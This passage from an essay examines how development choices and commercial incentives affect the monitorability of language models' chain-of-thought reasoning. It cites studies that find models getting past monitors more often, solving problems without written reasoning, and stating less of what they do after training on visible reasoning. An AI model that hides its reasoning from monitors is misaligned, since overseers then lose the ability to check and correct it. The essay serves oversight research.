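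OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines which development choices affect how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored. It uses two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write.

| Development choice | Effect that OpenAI reports |
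|---|---|
| Pretraining that lowers the base model's perplexity | Better at solving problems without written reasoning |
| Some changes to the architecture | Better at solving problems without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over written reasoning |
| Training on text that models generated | Can increase control over written reasoning |

The effect in the first row is the most troubling because developers aim for lower perplexity in pretraining, and Pachocki used it to track progress. Developers can't avoid this effect by leaving out one questionable technique.

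The third row reverses part of the March finding. The earlier result on reinforcement learning came from one model with about 7 billion parameters, trained only on maths. Leading developers train much larger models on a wider range of tasks, some of which may teach a model to follow instructions about its own writing. That is only a guess, but it would explain how both results could be right. OpenAI now expects models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent.

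Both measures test what a model can do, but a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect. They can indicate a risk to monitorability, but they don't measure it directly.

AISI, which tests models before their release, has found a similar trend. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, AISI tested how well models could solve maths problems without written working, and measured each problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. Earlier models could solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes, while Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. The article also reports that, in simulations, recent models got past monitors more often than earlier ones.

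In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to set out how oversight might weaken. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Outside evaluators also need permission to analyse a model's chain of thought. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Evaluators can learn less from even a legible chain of thought if the developer limits how they may analyse it.

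### Buyers and builders who choose transparency

The incentive argument also has to explain why some organisations choose transparency. For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications of public sector machine learning* (2017), the policy researcher Michael Veale interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning in the public sector, mostly public servants and contractors, in five OECD countries. Some teams had chosen simpler models because the staff who would use them were more likely to accept a system they could understand.

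This exception fits the argument, because a team that builds a tool for its own organisation soon learns if colleagues refuse to use it, so the people who choose the model bear some of the disadvantages of opacity. Choosing a simple model also improves performance in a sense that accuracy figures don't measure, since a tool that nobody uses has no benefit. But acceptance is a form of trust, and staff might accept a simple model that is wrong. Veale's interviews also covered the concern that people who know how a system works may be able to game it, which is a reason for secrecy that has little to do with performance.

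The sugar beet researchers had no product to sell, and they accepted a lower score on their ordinary test images so that their network would stop using the gel. A vendor might have found that decision hard to defend to customers who saw only the test score.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose much more than companies that sell to consumers. The three highest scorers in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers. These customers may have their own legal duties and staff who can read technical documents, so they have a reason to ask for disclosure and some power to insist on it. Competition for their business could then reward transparency. But none of the three companies is known for the most capable models, and a company that can't win on performance may advertise openness instead. The index can't separate these explanations because it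 compares different companies at one moment and doesn't track how a company's disclosure changes when its customers do.

Publishing a model's weights isn't enough to make a company transparent. IBM and AI21 Labs publish weights and averaged 81 for transparency, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also publish weights and averaged 30.

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than those that didn't. Wan and colleagues attribute most of this difference to information about how models may be used, such as usage policies, which is easy to publish and reveals little to rivals. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign, so the difference is weak evidence that the code changed anyone's behaviour.

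### Is pressure to blame, or ability?

Language models may become harder to monitor because they become more capable, just as a mathematician who improves may write down fewer steps because she needs fewer. If so, nobody chose performance over legibility. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI gave roughly this explanation in September, attributing the decline in Astra's monitorability to greater capability and not to the model's use of recurrent depth or direct training of the chain of thought.

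Others doubted this. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved Astra's performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. The commentary objects that OpenAI hadn't considered changes in the pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of how developers monitor chains of thought. OpenAI's November study doesn't settle what happened with Astra, but it found that some architectural changes help models reason without text, which makes architecture harder to dismiss as a cause.

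Pressure for performance matters in either case, because it leads developers to pursue capability and adopt such designs, but the remedy depends on the cause. If an architecture is responsible, a developer can use another and accept a slower or weaker model. If capability itself is responsible, the developer has to give up some of it or find ways to check the model that don't depend on its written reasoning.

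It seems possible to gain some capability without losing legibility, but doing so takes more computation. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, related work by OpenAI found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger model with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to check but needs more computation. Suppose the larger model uses four units of computation per token and writes 1,000 tokens, while the smaller uses one unit per token and writes 6,000. The legible answer takes 6,000 units instead of 4,000, and the user waits for six times as much text. A company that answers millions of questions a day would notice the added expense immediately, but might see the benefit only when something went wrong.

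Developers have at least recognised the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the five large developers in the middle of the index, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies publish monitorability tests. It also advises them not to train chains of thought to "look nice", but only "all else equal". That condition is seldom met in a competitive market, so a company could follow the advice and still train chains of thought to look nice whenever doing so improved its product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a comparison of small training runs at Google which suggests that training on visible reasoning led a model to state less of what it was doing.

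Rewarding legibility should help if the reward is the problem. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's answer. For a chain C and an answer Y to a given question, the standard measure of this is the mutual information

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone reads the chain, and H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading it. If a model gives two answers equally often, H(Y) is 1 bit. If reading the chain lets someone predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the chain carries about 0.53 bits of information about the answer.

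Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose earlier training had made their chains harder to monitor, for example by compressing them, and monitorability improved in all three. The method needs neither labels nor a monitor, so a model can't learn to optimize for a particular monitor. However, high mutual information doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, because a chain that contained only "the answer is B" would carry the full 1 bit without giving a reason.

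Reinforcement learning may not always reduce legibility. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studies how reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers affects the monitorability of a model's reasoning, and its title implies that monitorability improves without being trained for. Together with OpenAI's conflicting results on controllability, this suggests that the effect depends on the model, the tasks and what researchers measure.

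The experiments therefore support the causal claim that what developers reward in training affects how legible a model's reasoning is. At least in school maths, rewarding only correct answers can make it less legible. For companies and research fields, the evidence is a pattern that fits the incentive argument but also several others. A better test would follow similar vendors after some of their customers began to require disclosure, or after a court made some of them pay for damage that readable models could have prevented.
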